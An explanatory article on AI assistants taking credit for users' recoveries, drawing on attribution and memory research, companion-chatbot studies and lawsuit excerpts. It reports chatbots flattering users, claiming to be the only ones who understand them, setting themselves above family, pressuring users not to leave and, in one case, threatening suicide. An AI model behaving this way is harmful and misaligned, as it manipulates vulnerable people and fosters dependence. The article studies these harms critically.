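# When AI assistants take credit for users' recoveries and successes: dependence, loyalty and honest accounts of help

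## What it means for an assistant to claim credit for a user's recovery or success

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that replies in ordinary language and is used for work, advice and company. Many assistants keep notes about their users between conversations, so they can talk with a user about the user's own past. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, an optional feature, is devoted almost entirely to this. It looks back over a person's use of ChatGPT in 2025 and picks out themes from the conversations. Almost any story about someone's year explains why things went well or badly. An assistant claims credit when it describes true events in a way that gives it a larger part in the outcome than the evidence supports. Users who believe such a story may lose confidence in coping alone and grow more attached to the product.

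An invented case makes this concrete. Maya loses her job in January and is low for months. By June she is well and has a new job. In between, her sister phoned every week, Maya took up running, and she kept applying for work. She also had about 60 chats with an assistant, which edited her CV and suggested a sleep routine. Now she asks the assistant to look back over those months. It might answer like this:

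> You lost your job in January and were low for months, and we talked about sixty times. I edited your CV and gave you a sleep routine, and that was the turning point. By June you were well and back in work. I'm so glad I was there to get you through it.

Or like this:

> You lost your job in January and were low for months, but by June you were well and working. In that time your sister phoned every week, you took up running, and you kept applying. I edited your CV and suggested a sleep routine. The CV may have helped with the applications, but I can't tell how much, and I don't know what the routine did for you. Some of the improvement may just have come with time.

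Or like this:

> You lost your job in January, and by June you were well and working. You did that, with your sister phoning every week. You ran and kept applying for jobs. I'm only a program and I had no part in it.

None of these accounts gets a date wrong. The first leaves out Maya's sister, the running and the applications, and adds a causal claim ("that was the turning point") that the facts don't establish. The third sounds modest but is untrue, because the assistant did edit her CV. Only the second keeps to what anyone could know, and it doesn't try to divide the credit into shares, which is a harder problem.

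### The terms

An attribution is a judgement about what caused an event, such as one's own effort, a friend, a drug, time or an assistant. The idea comes from the psychologist Fritz Heider, and *Revisiting the relationship between attributional style and academic performance* gives the usual scholarly definition of attributions as the causal inferences people make to explain and predict behaviour. Bernard Weiner later sorted causes by locus (inside or outside the person), stability (likely to last or to change) and controllability (within the person's control or not). His theory ties these judgements to later feelings. Pride, for example, depends on locus, as *Technology, attributions, and emotions in post-secondary education* explains. Maya's running and her applications are causes inside her and under her control. The assistant is outside her, and its maker can change or withdraw it.

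*Revisiting the relationship* reports that students tend to attribute their academic successes to their own ability or effort, and their failures to luck or a hard exam. The research did not involve AI assistants, but it suggests that users would show some resistance if an assistant claimed credit for their success.

In a self-crediting account, an assistant describes true events but gives itself a larger causal role than the evidence supports, as in the first answer to Maya. An honest account states what the assistant contributed, who and what else contributed, and what nobody knows. The assistant doesn't have to understate its own part to protect the user's pride. In interviews for *Show Your Pride?*, a study of first-generation college students, one participant said she felt both proud of her achievements and very grateful to her mentors. A handful of interviews about human helpers can't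 settle how the two feelings usually combine, but they do show that someone can be grateful for help and still feel proud.

Dependence is difficulty or distress in coping without the assistant, beyond what its practical usefulness explains. If Maya's new job involves a lot of writing and she loses an afternoon to an outage, her irritation is not a sign of dependence, because the assistant's usefulness explains it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations and graded users' reliance. At the lowest level, the assistant is one tool among many. At the moderate level, the user has trouble functioning without it and feels distress when it is unavailable. At the severe level, the user cannot get through a day without it. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults similarly described habitual use, fading abilities and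 lost confidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines emotional dependence more clinically, in terms of craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. It cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people. Attachment is a broader category than dependence, so the number of dependent users could be much lower.

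Loyalty is a lasting preference for one assistant that holds even when alternatives would serve the user as well. The clearest public display of something like it concerned GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the protest hashtag #keep4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% appealed to trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 28.2% argued that no equivalent replacement existed. The appeals to trust, support or continuity come closer to loyalty as defined here than the arguments about replacement, which are ordinary consumer judgements, right or wrong. One user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026)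 wrote of having "lost my digital friend". Wu's categories do not separate out people who credited GPT-4o with a recovery, so the posts illustrate loyalty but do not show where it came from.

Engagement is measured use, such as session length, number of messages, return visits and subscription renewals. A company can count these directly, but it can only infer whether a person is dependent or loyal. Maya might open the assistant every day in her new job because it is useful, and her usage data would look much like that of someone who cannot cope without it.

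### Three kinds of event and three roles

Maya's half-year included a recovery, a success and a hard time, and an assistant's claim to credit means something different for each. A recovery is a return to health or ordinary functioning. The alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out is time, since many low spells lift without any help. A success is an achievement, such as Maya's new job, and the alternative explanations are the person's own work, other people's decisions and luck. A hard time is a difficult period, whether or not it has ended. It may have no good outcome to take credit for, so an assistant can claim only to have been there and to have cared.

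People often talk to chatbots about hard times. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, studied 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Emotional and social support came up in 80.3% of the sessions, though some of that will have been role-play. Some of these conversations are with companion chatbots, which are designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes one called Alaric, which tended to respond to a participant with emotional support and expressions of care that may have reinforced the participant's reliance on their romantic relationship. Another participant felt sad that they were venting to an AI because they had no one else.

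An assistant can cast itself as the source of the idea or understanding that changed things, as the rescuer who pulled the user out, or as the only one who understood. The last role places it above other people who helped, such as a sister who phoned every week. Users assign all three roles without any visible claim from the assistant. Sharma and colleagues' summaries of Claude conversations include users writing "you've opened my eyes", "thank you for saving the day Claude" and "you're the only one who understands me". The wording is illustrative, not verbatim, and the first two phrases come from users who had taken up false beliefs with the assistant's encouragement. An assistant that claims such a role may therefore be confirming something the user already half believes.

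### Why this is not a false memory

Chatbots can induce false memories, which are recollections of things that did not happen or happened quite differently. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery, then had a chatbot question some of them about it. Five questions contained false details, including one that implied the robbers had come by car when they had walked. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to agree with wrong answers and elaborate on them. People questioned by the chatbot formed false memories on 36.4% of the five test items, compared with 10.8% for people who were not questioned this way, and the chatbot group's rate had not fallen a week later.

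The equivalent for Maya would be a false memory that her sister stopped phoning in March, which phone records could correct. After the assistant takes credit, she still remembers every call, but she thinks differently about what the calls did and feels differently about the assistant when she looks back.

Research on people suggests that the feeling around an event can change without making memory of the facts less accurate. In imagery rescripting, a treatment for traumatic memories, the patient pictures the bad event again and then imagines a better ending, with the aim of changing what the memory means. Ganslmeier, Kunze and colleagues (2022), in *The dilemma of trauma-focused therapy*, had 100 healthy students do a staged job interview, mental arithmetic and a children's song in front of two stern examiners. Two days later, half of them rescripted the experience. Their positive mood rose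 straight afterwards, while the other half's did not. A week later, the rescripting group reported about three incorrect details each, no more than before, and they recalled more correct ones. The study applies only partly to Maya's case. It measured mood, not meaning, and the students knew they were inventing the new endings, whereas a user who hears a self-crediting account isn't told that any of it is invented.

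The source-of-insight role is a borderline case. Who first had an idea is a fact about the past, and people often misremember it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people come up with ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot, and asked them a week later where each idea had come from. When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, the odds of naming the right source were 95% lower than when the person had done both. So if the assistant told Maya that it had suggested running, it would be planting a false memory in the ordinary sense, and she might well not notice.

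### No intention needed

A trained habit of speech would have the same effect on Maya, even if the assistant didn't want gratitude and the company had no plan to extract it. Developers collect people's ratings of responses and train a preference model to predict which responses people will prefer. The model's output serves as the reward, the number that further training pushes the assistant to raise. Developers now use other signals too, but ratings still matter.

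They can also produce behaviour that nobody intended. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward, along with other changes. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Early trials with users had looked good, but the company began withdrawing the update three days after launch. The problem there was flattery, but an assistant could learn to claim credit in the same way.

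Memory offers a second route. Long-term memory is on by default in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the companion chatbot Replika, according to *FORGETMENOT* (2026). *PersistBench* (2026) describes the simplest design, in which the system stores short statements about the user and adds them to the prompt of each new session. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives an example that ChatGPT saved without being asked: "User prefers work-life balance". Newer versions rewrite what they store more. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that draws on many chats and revises entries over time, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the company may also train its models on chats and remembered information when a user's settings allow it.

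Such a store mostly holds what passed through the chat. It contains all 60 of Maya's conversations, but her sister appears only if Maya mentioned her. Rewriting can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) found that memory systems turned casual, hedged remarks into flat assertions, which AI agents then obeyed as if someone had verified them, even with no attacker involved. Kwon tested permissions in constructed settings, so it is a guess that the same happens with life stories. For example, Maya might write in April that the sleep thing might have helped a bit, and by June the stored note could record that the sleep routine helped her recover.

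### The suspected chain

A retelling could lead to dependence and loyalty through several steps, but each step is a hypothesis, and the chain would weaken or break if any one failed. The assistant gives Maya the first retelling, and she believes it because she can't see how the same months would have gone without the assistant. She gives it more of the credit and her own running and applying less. Her self-efficacy, or confidence that she could cope with losing another job, then drops. At the next setback she turns to the assistant sooner and finds it harder to manage without it, which is dependence. She is also grateful, and her gratitude may become loyalty to that one product. Dependence and loyalty both bring her back more often and make her more likely to rate the assistant well. If the developer trains on those ratings and usage figures, retellings like the first one earn more reward,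 and later versions of the assistant produce them more often.

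## What chatbots have said about their part in users' lives

The suspected chain begins with an assistant taking too much credit, but the published evidence of this is patchy. Chatbots have often told users that they see and understand them, or that they will stay when other people don't. Claims to have caused a recovery are much harder to find. In the closest published examples, the user gives the credit and the chatbot at most accepts it.

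"I understood you when nobody else did" compares the assistant with Maya's sister, while "I got you through it" is a claim about what caused Maya's recovery. An assistant could make either claim without the other, though a user who believes the comparison may find the causal claim easier to accept.

It also matters who first credits the assistant. If Maya writes "you saved me" and the assistant answers "I'm so glad I was there", the attribution is user-led, and the assistant's fault, if any, is letting an exaggeration stand. If Maya asks only for a look back and the assistant calls its own advice the turning point, the attribution is assistant-led. The difference is harder to tell in long conversations, because a chatbot may have encouraged a view for weeks before the user puts it into words.

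### Who gives the credit for feeling better

The fullest recent collection of AI companions' own words comes from *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, September 2026), a study based on interviews with 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of about 18 and 25. The interviews lasted 66 minutes on average. Thirteen participants then searched their chat histories and shared excerpts in response to prompts, such as one about a bedtime conversation. Some had used companion apps like Replika and Character.AI, and others had used ChatGPT, Claude or Grok as a partner.

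One of them, a 19-year-old man, told his Grok companion that he felt a bit down. It asked him to describe his feelings. He did, and said that its words had made him feel better. The companion replied "that makes me so happy to hear" and asked him to tell it more, accepting the credit and using it to keep the conversation going. He was in a fairly good position to judge whether it had helped, since his mood had changed within a single conversation, whereas Maya would be judging a period of six months.

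A 20-year-old who used Kindroid, another companion app, told the researchers that his companion helped his mental health and was worth $40. He explained that when he complained that his family didn't understand his autism, the companion would say its own family had hated its being autistic too. The chatbot didn't claim credit for helping him, but his good opinion of its help rested partly on a shared past it had invented.

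Teenagers who write about AI companions online also give them credit. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) draws on 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. These were selected from 895,600 posts in 260 communities, using keywords and a language model's guesses about which users were 13 to 17. One user wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that an age restriction had shut them out. Another said that trying out pronouns in a chat had helped them realise that their assigned gender did not fit. A third had practised romantic conversations with the AI and credited it with the confidence to tell a crush how they felt. This user came away more able to do something without the chatbot, which runs against the suspected link between crediting a chatbot and depending on it.

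In other posts, one user described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another described a panic attack on waking to find the site down. The researchers paraphrased the quotations to protect the users, and they could not verify anyone's age.

In these posts, all the credit is given by users to chatbots, partly because of how the study collected quotations. The researchers had a model extract them from the posts and told it to leave out copied chatbot text unless the user also shared a relevant experience. Even if chatbots constantly claimed credit in the underlying conversations, the study would have missed most of those claims.

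A writer for Coda Story describes turning to ChatGPT after a long-distance relationship ended. She spent a night telling it things she had not yet told her sister or closest friends, and she kept messaging it for weeks, sometimes compulsively and at parties. At one vulnerable moment it listed her loneliness, her fears and her strength, and added, "I remember you, Irina." She writes that she believed it. In the next sentences she says that sadness no longer woke her before dawn, that she had lost the desperate need to contact her ex, and that she no longer felt she needed a therapist.

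ChatGPT claimed to have remembered her. She was the one who suggested that it had also made her better, and she did so only by putting the sentences side by side. Some weeks had passed, so time may explain part of any improvement. After talking to researchers, she came to fear that the chatbot had robbed her of a real therapeutic process, although nothing about the original nights had changed.

The same article includes a much plainer claim of credit from the company itself. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said on a podcast that he hears stories of "people who have rehabilitated marriages" and repaired relationships with estranged relatives. He was passing on what users had said, and listeners could not know what else had helped those marriages. Companies also write some of the words that users may take for a chatbot's. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot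 Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the message that Character.AI showed people who were deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". That message is part of the product's interface, so it is little evidence of what a model has learned to write.

### Companions that claim to understand and to stay

Claims of special understanding are better documented. Chen and Hiniker report that companions framed the relationship as unique and irreplaceable. They add that some presented themselves as the only ones who could truly understand the user, and said that family or friends would not understand or did not deserve the user's confidence.

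The example they give is milder than that summary. A 23-year-old woman's parents did not want her to go to a concert. Her companion told her that they might not understand how precious that kind of emotional fulfilment was to her, and promised to stay by her side even if other people did not understand her. She had brought up the disagreement, but the companion introduced the contrast between her parents and itself, so the claim was assistant-led. However, the disagreement was about a concert, and the companion said only that her parents "might" not understand.

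In another case, a 21-year-old woman was visiting her boyfriend when her Character.AI companion openly compared itself with him in notifications to her phone, including "What does he do for you?" and "I could be better." She disliked the messages. The first comes close to the subject of credit, because the companion was prompting her to weigh what each of them contributes to her life.

A third participant, a Replika user, had asked her companion whether she would end up dying alone with her cats. It told her that she would meet many people, "and you have me". She said this made her see it less like a tool and more like a person. When she later said she would like to go out and talk to people, the companion agreed that she should but again offered itself as a fallback, reminding her that until then she always had it. She described this in an interview years later and did not take part in the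 diary stage, so the wording may be approximate.

A man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying. It answered that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it "when you're busy or life starts getting better", and he began reassuring it. The companion treated his getting better as a danger to the relationship instead of claiming credit for it. Similarly, when the Replika user decided after an exam that she no longer needed the companion's support, its farewell made her second-guess deleting the app. In the most extreme case, a user-made Character.AI character, based on a mentally ill character from a book, threatened suicide if the participant left.

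Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning features that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and tend relationships. They argue that the companions are designed to hold on to users, but their interviews and excerpts show what the companions wrote, not what the makers intended. The study is good evidence that companions make these claims but poor evidence of how often, because the sample is small, some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which parts of their histories to share.

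### Chat logs quoted in court

Lawsuits have made longer extracts from chat logs public, though the plaintiffs' lawyers choose which ones. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT set itself up as the only one who understood him and drew him away from his family.

In the first, Adam had said that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT ranked itself above the brother, replying that he had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. "But me? I've seen it all", it wrote, adding that it was still there and still his friend.

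In the second, Adam told ChatGPT that it was the only one who knew about his suicide attempts. ChatGPT thanked him for his trust and wrote of "being the only one who carries that truth for you". Adam had made the claim first, and as far as ChatGPT could tell, it was true. ChatGPT could have truthfully accepted it and still pressed him to tell someone else.

In the third, Adam said that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. ChatGPT wrote: "You're not invisible to me. I saw it. I see you." Of all the published lines, this one comes closest to taking credit. It presents his mother as the person who failed to see him and the chatbot as the one who did. It leaves out that Adam had sent ChatGPT a photograph and asked about it, while his mother had one brief chance to notice. Still, the chatbot was claiming to have seen his pain, and there was no recovery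 for it to take credit for.

The parents also allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam calling it his "primary lifeline". If so, the description came from Adam himself, and storing it could have influenced later conversations.

Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused Adam's death and blames, at least in part, his misuse of it. In its filing, the company also says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly sought help from people he trusted and that they had ignored him. ChatGPT may therefore have agreed with a view Adam already held, that nobody saw him. OpenAI (2025) says that the original complaint used selected portions of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check whether Adam or ChatGPT expressed that view first.

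The case has not been resolved. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped it with 12 others for joint handling (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the group was still growing in October. The advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law had just helped file four more suits, which it expected to be added to the group. In the same week eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, alleging among other things that the company used flattery and imitated emotion to build dependency.

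Other complaints quote promises to stay. The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told Lines, who survived a suicide attempt, "I'm here to support you" minutes before he lost consciousness. Tech Justice Law publishes the complaint, and many of the organisation's suits are now part of the San Francisco proceeding. Coda Story quotes another line, "With you to the last breath and beyond", which ChatGPT reportedly wrote to Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. Without the earlier messages, nobody can tell whether he or the chatbot introduced the idea. The suit for his mother's estate is also part of the San Francisco proceeding. In April 2026 a federal judge let a separate suit for Soelberg's own estate go ahead, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

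In the best-known case against Character.AI, Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) cites court documents that describe a chatbot encouraging him to "come home" to it in the moments before he died. Garcia also told Congress that a chatbot had posed as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist, according to CBS News' *AI company, Google settle lawsuit over Florida teen's suicide*. None of this amounts to a claim that a chatbot had helped him, although posing as a therapist lends authority to anything a chatbot says about what helps. Character.AI, its founders and Google settled this case and four others in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so the allegations about the chatbots' words will not go to trial.

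### How often it happens

The available counts are of chatbots' agreement, flattery and affection, and they come from people who reported harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, 95 of them from the affected people themselves. In 59 reports, about a third, clinicians judged that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. A chatbot can validate beliefs without claiming any part in the person's life, so this figure is only indirect evidence about chatbots taking credit. The researchers could not verify the reports and warn against using them to estimate prevalence.

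In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 users who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They used a language model to label each message for 28 behaviours, including a chatbot's claim to a unique understanding of the user. Signs of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Such messages may keep people engaged, but people who are already absorbed may also draw more of them from the chatbot.

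There appears to be no published count of how often assistants claim credit for users' recoveries, whether or not the user offers it first. The study of 1.5 million Claude conversations gives examples of users' thanks but doesn't count assistants' claims of credit. Studies of harm and lawsuits are also poor sources, since people seldom sue over a recovery or report one to a support group. Morrin and colleagues found a recovery in only 8 of their 185 reports, and those were recoveries from the harm. To settle the question, researchers would need complete, ordinary conversations in which someone who is now well looks back with an assistant, so that they could see who raised the subject of credit.

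Chatbots may claim credit unprompted less often than they agree with users who give it to them, because a flattering chatbot tends to credit the user. A chatbot told one of Moore and colleagues' participants, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding", and a woman's AI companion in Chen and Hiniker's study ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". Flattering Maya means agreeing with her about who pulled her through, which includes accepting the credit if she gives it to the assistant.

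## How a retelling shifts credit while every fact stays true

The assistant's wording matters a great deal, whether Maya or the assistant first raises the question of credit. The assistant can shift credit towards itself in at least six ways without getting a date or an event wrong.

The simplest way to shift credit is to leave out the other helpers. "You lost your job in January, we talked about sixty times, and by June you were well" is accurate, but it omits Maya's sister, her running and her applications. Many readers will assume the chats caused the recovery, though the sentence contains no such claim, because the chats are the only thing left between January and June.

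An assistant claims credit openly when it uses causal verbs. "I suggested a sleep routine" reports something the assistant did, while "I fixed your sleep" and "I pulled you through" report results. They also make Maya the object of the sentence, someone to whom a recovery happened. The claim may well be wrong, but no one could disprove it with a log or diary, because being pulled through is not an event with a date.

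An assistant can also make its help look bigger by making the user's starting point sound worse than it was. "In January you saw no way forward" might be a fair paraphrase of a message Maya sent at two in the morning, but she also applied for a job that week. Such messages are probably easy to find in a chat history, because people have more reason to write to an assistant about their mood on a terrible night than on an ordinary one.

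"Without our talks you'd still be stuck" is a claim about the assistant's counterfactual contribution, which is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without the assistant. Nobody saw how Maya's spring would have gone without the assistant, so neither of them can check the claim.

The word "we" can also shift credit. In "we kept applying, and in June we got the job", it is fair for the CV, which Maya wrote and the assistant edited, but much less fair for the interview. Sports fans and proud parents often use "we" this way without harm, because everyone knows who did what. That is less obvious when the work happened in a chat window, and the study by Zindulka and colleagues found that people are poor at remembering which ideas came from a chatbot.

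Finally, an assistant can treat one chat as the turning point: "Everything changed after our talk on 14 March." The talk took place, and Maya did feel better in the following days. But she had sixty chats between January and June, or one every two or three days, so almost any improvement would have begun shortly after a chat, and also within a week of a call from her sister.

An account becomes self-crediting when its omissions and emphases repeatedly favour the assistant. Every short account leaves things out, and a single omission or a friendly "we" is not enough to show bias.

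### Forgetting what the speaker leaves out

Research on conversations between people suggests that leaving out the sister's calls could make Maya less likely to think of them later.

In one experiment in *Silence Is Not Golden* (Cuc, Koppel and Hirst, 2007), 28 pairs of people read a 503-word story about a boy's day. One member of each pair, the speaker, then completed prompts about some of the events in some of the episodes, while the listener judged how accurate the answers were. Twenty minutes later, everyone wrote down what they could recall. They remembered the events covered by the prompts best and the other events from those same episodes worst. Their recall of episodes that had not come up at all fell in between, so retelling part of an episode hurt memory for the rest of it more than not mentioning the episode did.

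The usual explanation is that calling up one memory suppresses others that compete with it. Psychologists call this retrieval-induced forgetting, and it is "socially shared" when a listener silently remembers along with the speaker. In another experiment, with 76 people and lists of word pairs, the effect appeared in listeners who were checking the speaker's accuracy but not in those who were rating how smoothly the speaker talked. Maya may therefore find her sister's calls harder to recall if she carefully checks the assistant's account against her own memory than if she skims it. The effect also appeared when 40 people retold a story together in their own words, so it doesn't depend on the artificial prompts.

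Stone, Barnier and colleagues (2012), in *Forgetting Our Personal Past*, studied real-life memories, which are closer to someone's own recovery than stories and word lists are. They asked 48 strangers for 30 personal memories each, in response to cue words such as "happy" or "tragedy". In a second session, they paired the strangers up, and in half of the pairs the speaker recalled aloud a selection of the listener's memories. Maya is in roughly the same position as these listeners, hearing someone else go over her past. After a ten-minute puzzle, the listeners recalled 80% of the memories the speaker had gone over and 67% of those from cue words that never came up. They recalled only 44% of the memories that the speaker had left out but that shared a cue word with the ones the speaker chose.

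Only about a dozen listeners were in that condition, but the pattern held in three more experiments, two of them with couples. When partners listened to a selection of their own memories, the figures were 45% for the related memories left out and 72% for the unrelated ones. The length of the relationship made no detectable difference.

These results apply only partly to Maya. In Stone and colleagues' study, "related" memories shared a cue word and usually nothing else, whereas the calls and the chats belong to the same few months. In that respect her case looks more like the story experiments. The participants also had just 60 seconds per cue word, minutes after the retelling, and failing to produce a memory in that time doesn't mean they had lost it. Maya would surely remember the calls if anyone asked about them, but she might think of them less readily when she wonders what got her better,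 and that could affect her answer.

Time is a bigger problem for the comparison, because Maya would be looking back over half a year. Abel and Baeuml (2015), in *Selective memory retrieval in social groups*, found that selective recall impaired listeners' memory when they still had good access to the context in which they had learned the material, but improved it when that access was poor. Old memories may be more like the second case, so a one-sided account of January could even bring the sister's calls back to mind. However, Coman, Manier and Hirst (2009), in *Forgetting the unforgettable through conversation*, found a version of the forgetting effect for memories of the September 11 attacks, even though those memories were years old, emotional and well rehearsed. As Stone and colleagues point out, that study measured how quickly people recognised the memories, so it showed slower access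 rather than forgetting.

All of these speakers were people. A chatbot interviewer did change what people remembered in Chan and colleagues' experiment, but it planted false details about a robbery, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a chatbot mentions only some of the true details.

### A worse start and a grateful audience

Even without an assistant's influence, Maya may remember her starting point as worse than it was. In 1984 the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. All of the students rated their skills at the start, and after the course Conway and Ross asked them to recall those ratings as exactly as they could. Those who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they really had, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course did not raise grades, but by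 remembering a worse start, the students could believe that it had worked.

These students seem to have remembered their old skills as worse than they were because they expected the course to help and had put work into it. Nobody had told them their skills used to be terrible. A user who has spent sixty conversations on getting better has a similar reason to remember January as worse than it was, and an assistant that agrees with her would reinforce the bias. Unlike the students, Maya did recover, so a darker memory of January would exaggerate a real change.

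An assistant with access to the original chats could also correct this bias, which Conway and Ross's students could not do for themselves. If Maya writes that she was hopeless all winter, the assistant could point out that on 20 January she sounded quite cheerful about an application. Whether it does depends on which messages it retrieves and how it uses them.

A second line of research examines how people's own descriptions can change what they remember. In a 1978 experiment by Tory Higgins and William Rholes, people read an essay about a man called Donald and then described him, without giving his name, to someone who had to work out who he was. They believed that this person either liked or disliked Donald, and they slanted their descriptions to match. Later, their own memories of the essay leaned the same way. Psychologists call this effect "saying-is-believing". It disappeared in people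 who expected to send a message but never produced one. Todorov, in *Communication effects on memory and judgment*, likewise found that the audience's attitude affected people's memory and judgement through the descriptions they gave.

This effect changes the speaker's memory, so Maya would not trigger it just by reading an account in which the assistant credits itself. She would have to say something similar herself, such as by typing "you got me through the worst months of my life" to the assistant or posting it online for other fans of the product. People tend to be generous in thank-you messages, and she may leave out her sister simply to be polite, since people don't usually thank one helper by listing the others. If saying-is-believing carries over, this polite exaggeration could then shape how she remembers the spring.

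This effect may not carry over to AI assistants. Some psychologists think people come to believe their own slanted version because they feel they share a view of the world with their audience. A user who thinks of the assistant as a polite search engine might thank it without slanting anything, or slant the message without coming to believe it. Someone who confides in a companion chatbot every night seems more likely to slant the message and then believe it.

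### The recovery as a life story

People carry a story about their lives that explains who they are and how they came to be that way, which psychologists call narrative identity. McAdams and McLean (2013), in *Narrative Identity*, describe it as an evolving life story that combines a reconstructed past with an imagined future and gives a life some unity and purpose. People develop it largely by repeatedly telling their stories to others, who react to the stories and reinterpret them.

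Researchers in this field ask people to describe scenes from their lives and then code the accounts for recurring features. One is redemption, in which a bad event leads to a good outcome, as when a narrator says a father's death brought the rest of the family closer. Another is agency, or how much the people in the story change their own lives.

Recoveries fit the redemption pattern almost by definition, since they start badly and end well. People also have reasons to tell them this way. McAdams and McLean argue that cultures supply ready-made plots, and redemption is a familiar one in the United States. Therapists often help clients find a more hopeful way to tell what happened to them. People who find positive meaning in hard times also tend to report higher well-being, although research has not settled whether the stories improve well-being or people who feel better tell happier stories.

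Such a plot needs a moment when things change, and real recoveries often don't have one. Maya's mood lifted over months, with good and bad weeks, and her weekly calls and morning runs were so regular that none stands out. A chat, though, has a date, a beginning and an end, and sometimes a memorable line. If Maya asks for the turning point of her year, it is far easier for the assistant to find a chat that looks like one than to answer that there wasn't one.

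A story can keep its redemption while taking agency away from the person who recovered. When an assistant says, "You were at rock bottom, and I pulled you out," the ending is still happy, but Maya is no longer the person who changes things. She can easily accept this account because it has the shape she would probably have chosen for her story anyway. It may still be harmful, since former therapy patients in better health tend to tell their recovery as their own victory.

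Other people's agreement helps settle what a story means. McAdams and McLean cite a study in which the more a couple agreed on what a shared memory meant, the more likely the teller was to keep that meaning. They also cite experiments in which people told more elaborate personal stories to attentive listeners than to distracted ones. A chatbot responds attentively to every message and tends to agree, so it could be an unusually good audience for a story, including a lopsided one. But the research on agreement concerned partners, whose opinion matters to the teller, and most users probably don't give an assistant's opinion the same weight.

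### A record with one side

Even an assistant trying to give a fair account of Maya's half-year would have trouble, because it has sixty chats to work from and knows only what Maya happened to type about her sister's calls.

The most detailed evidence on what assistants store comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, for which 80 ChatGPT users gave researchers their data. Of these users, 65 had a total of 2,050 saved memories. The system had created 96% of them without a detected request from the user, and about half contained psychological information such as wishes, feelings or beliefs. One recorded that the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because of money problems and limited access to doctors. If an assistant later used this note to summarise the user's year, it would be working from a record that already described its own role.

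The researchers found the notes fairly faithful to the chats. They classed 84% as directly grounded in what the users had typed, and a language model acting as judge rated only 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. But a memory store can match every chat and still give a poor picture of the user's life. If Maya never wrote about her sister, a memory that leaves her sister out is accurate by this measure.

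Of the psychological memories, 73% recorded desires, including preferences and goals, and only 14% recorded emotions. ChatGPT might therefore have saved that Maya wants to take up running, but nothing about the mornings when she ran. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to save health details unless the user asks, but 35% of the participants had some health information in their saved memories. The record of Maya's low months could therefore have gaps she wouldn't expect.

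That study covers an older design, in which ChatGPT kept a list of separate notes. In the newer one, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, a note about a planned trip becomes a note about a past one after the date goes by, even though the date can't show that the trip took place. If the same thing happened to a note that Maya planned to try the assistant's sleep routine, the assistant might later credit the routine with her recovery even if she never used it. This is a guess, and OpenAI's announcement gives no example of such an error.

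OpenAI evaluates memory on whether ChatGPT carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. These are sensible goals for an assistant that plans trips and recommends camera equipment, but a memory could meet all three and contain nothing about Maya's sister.

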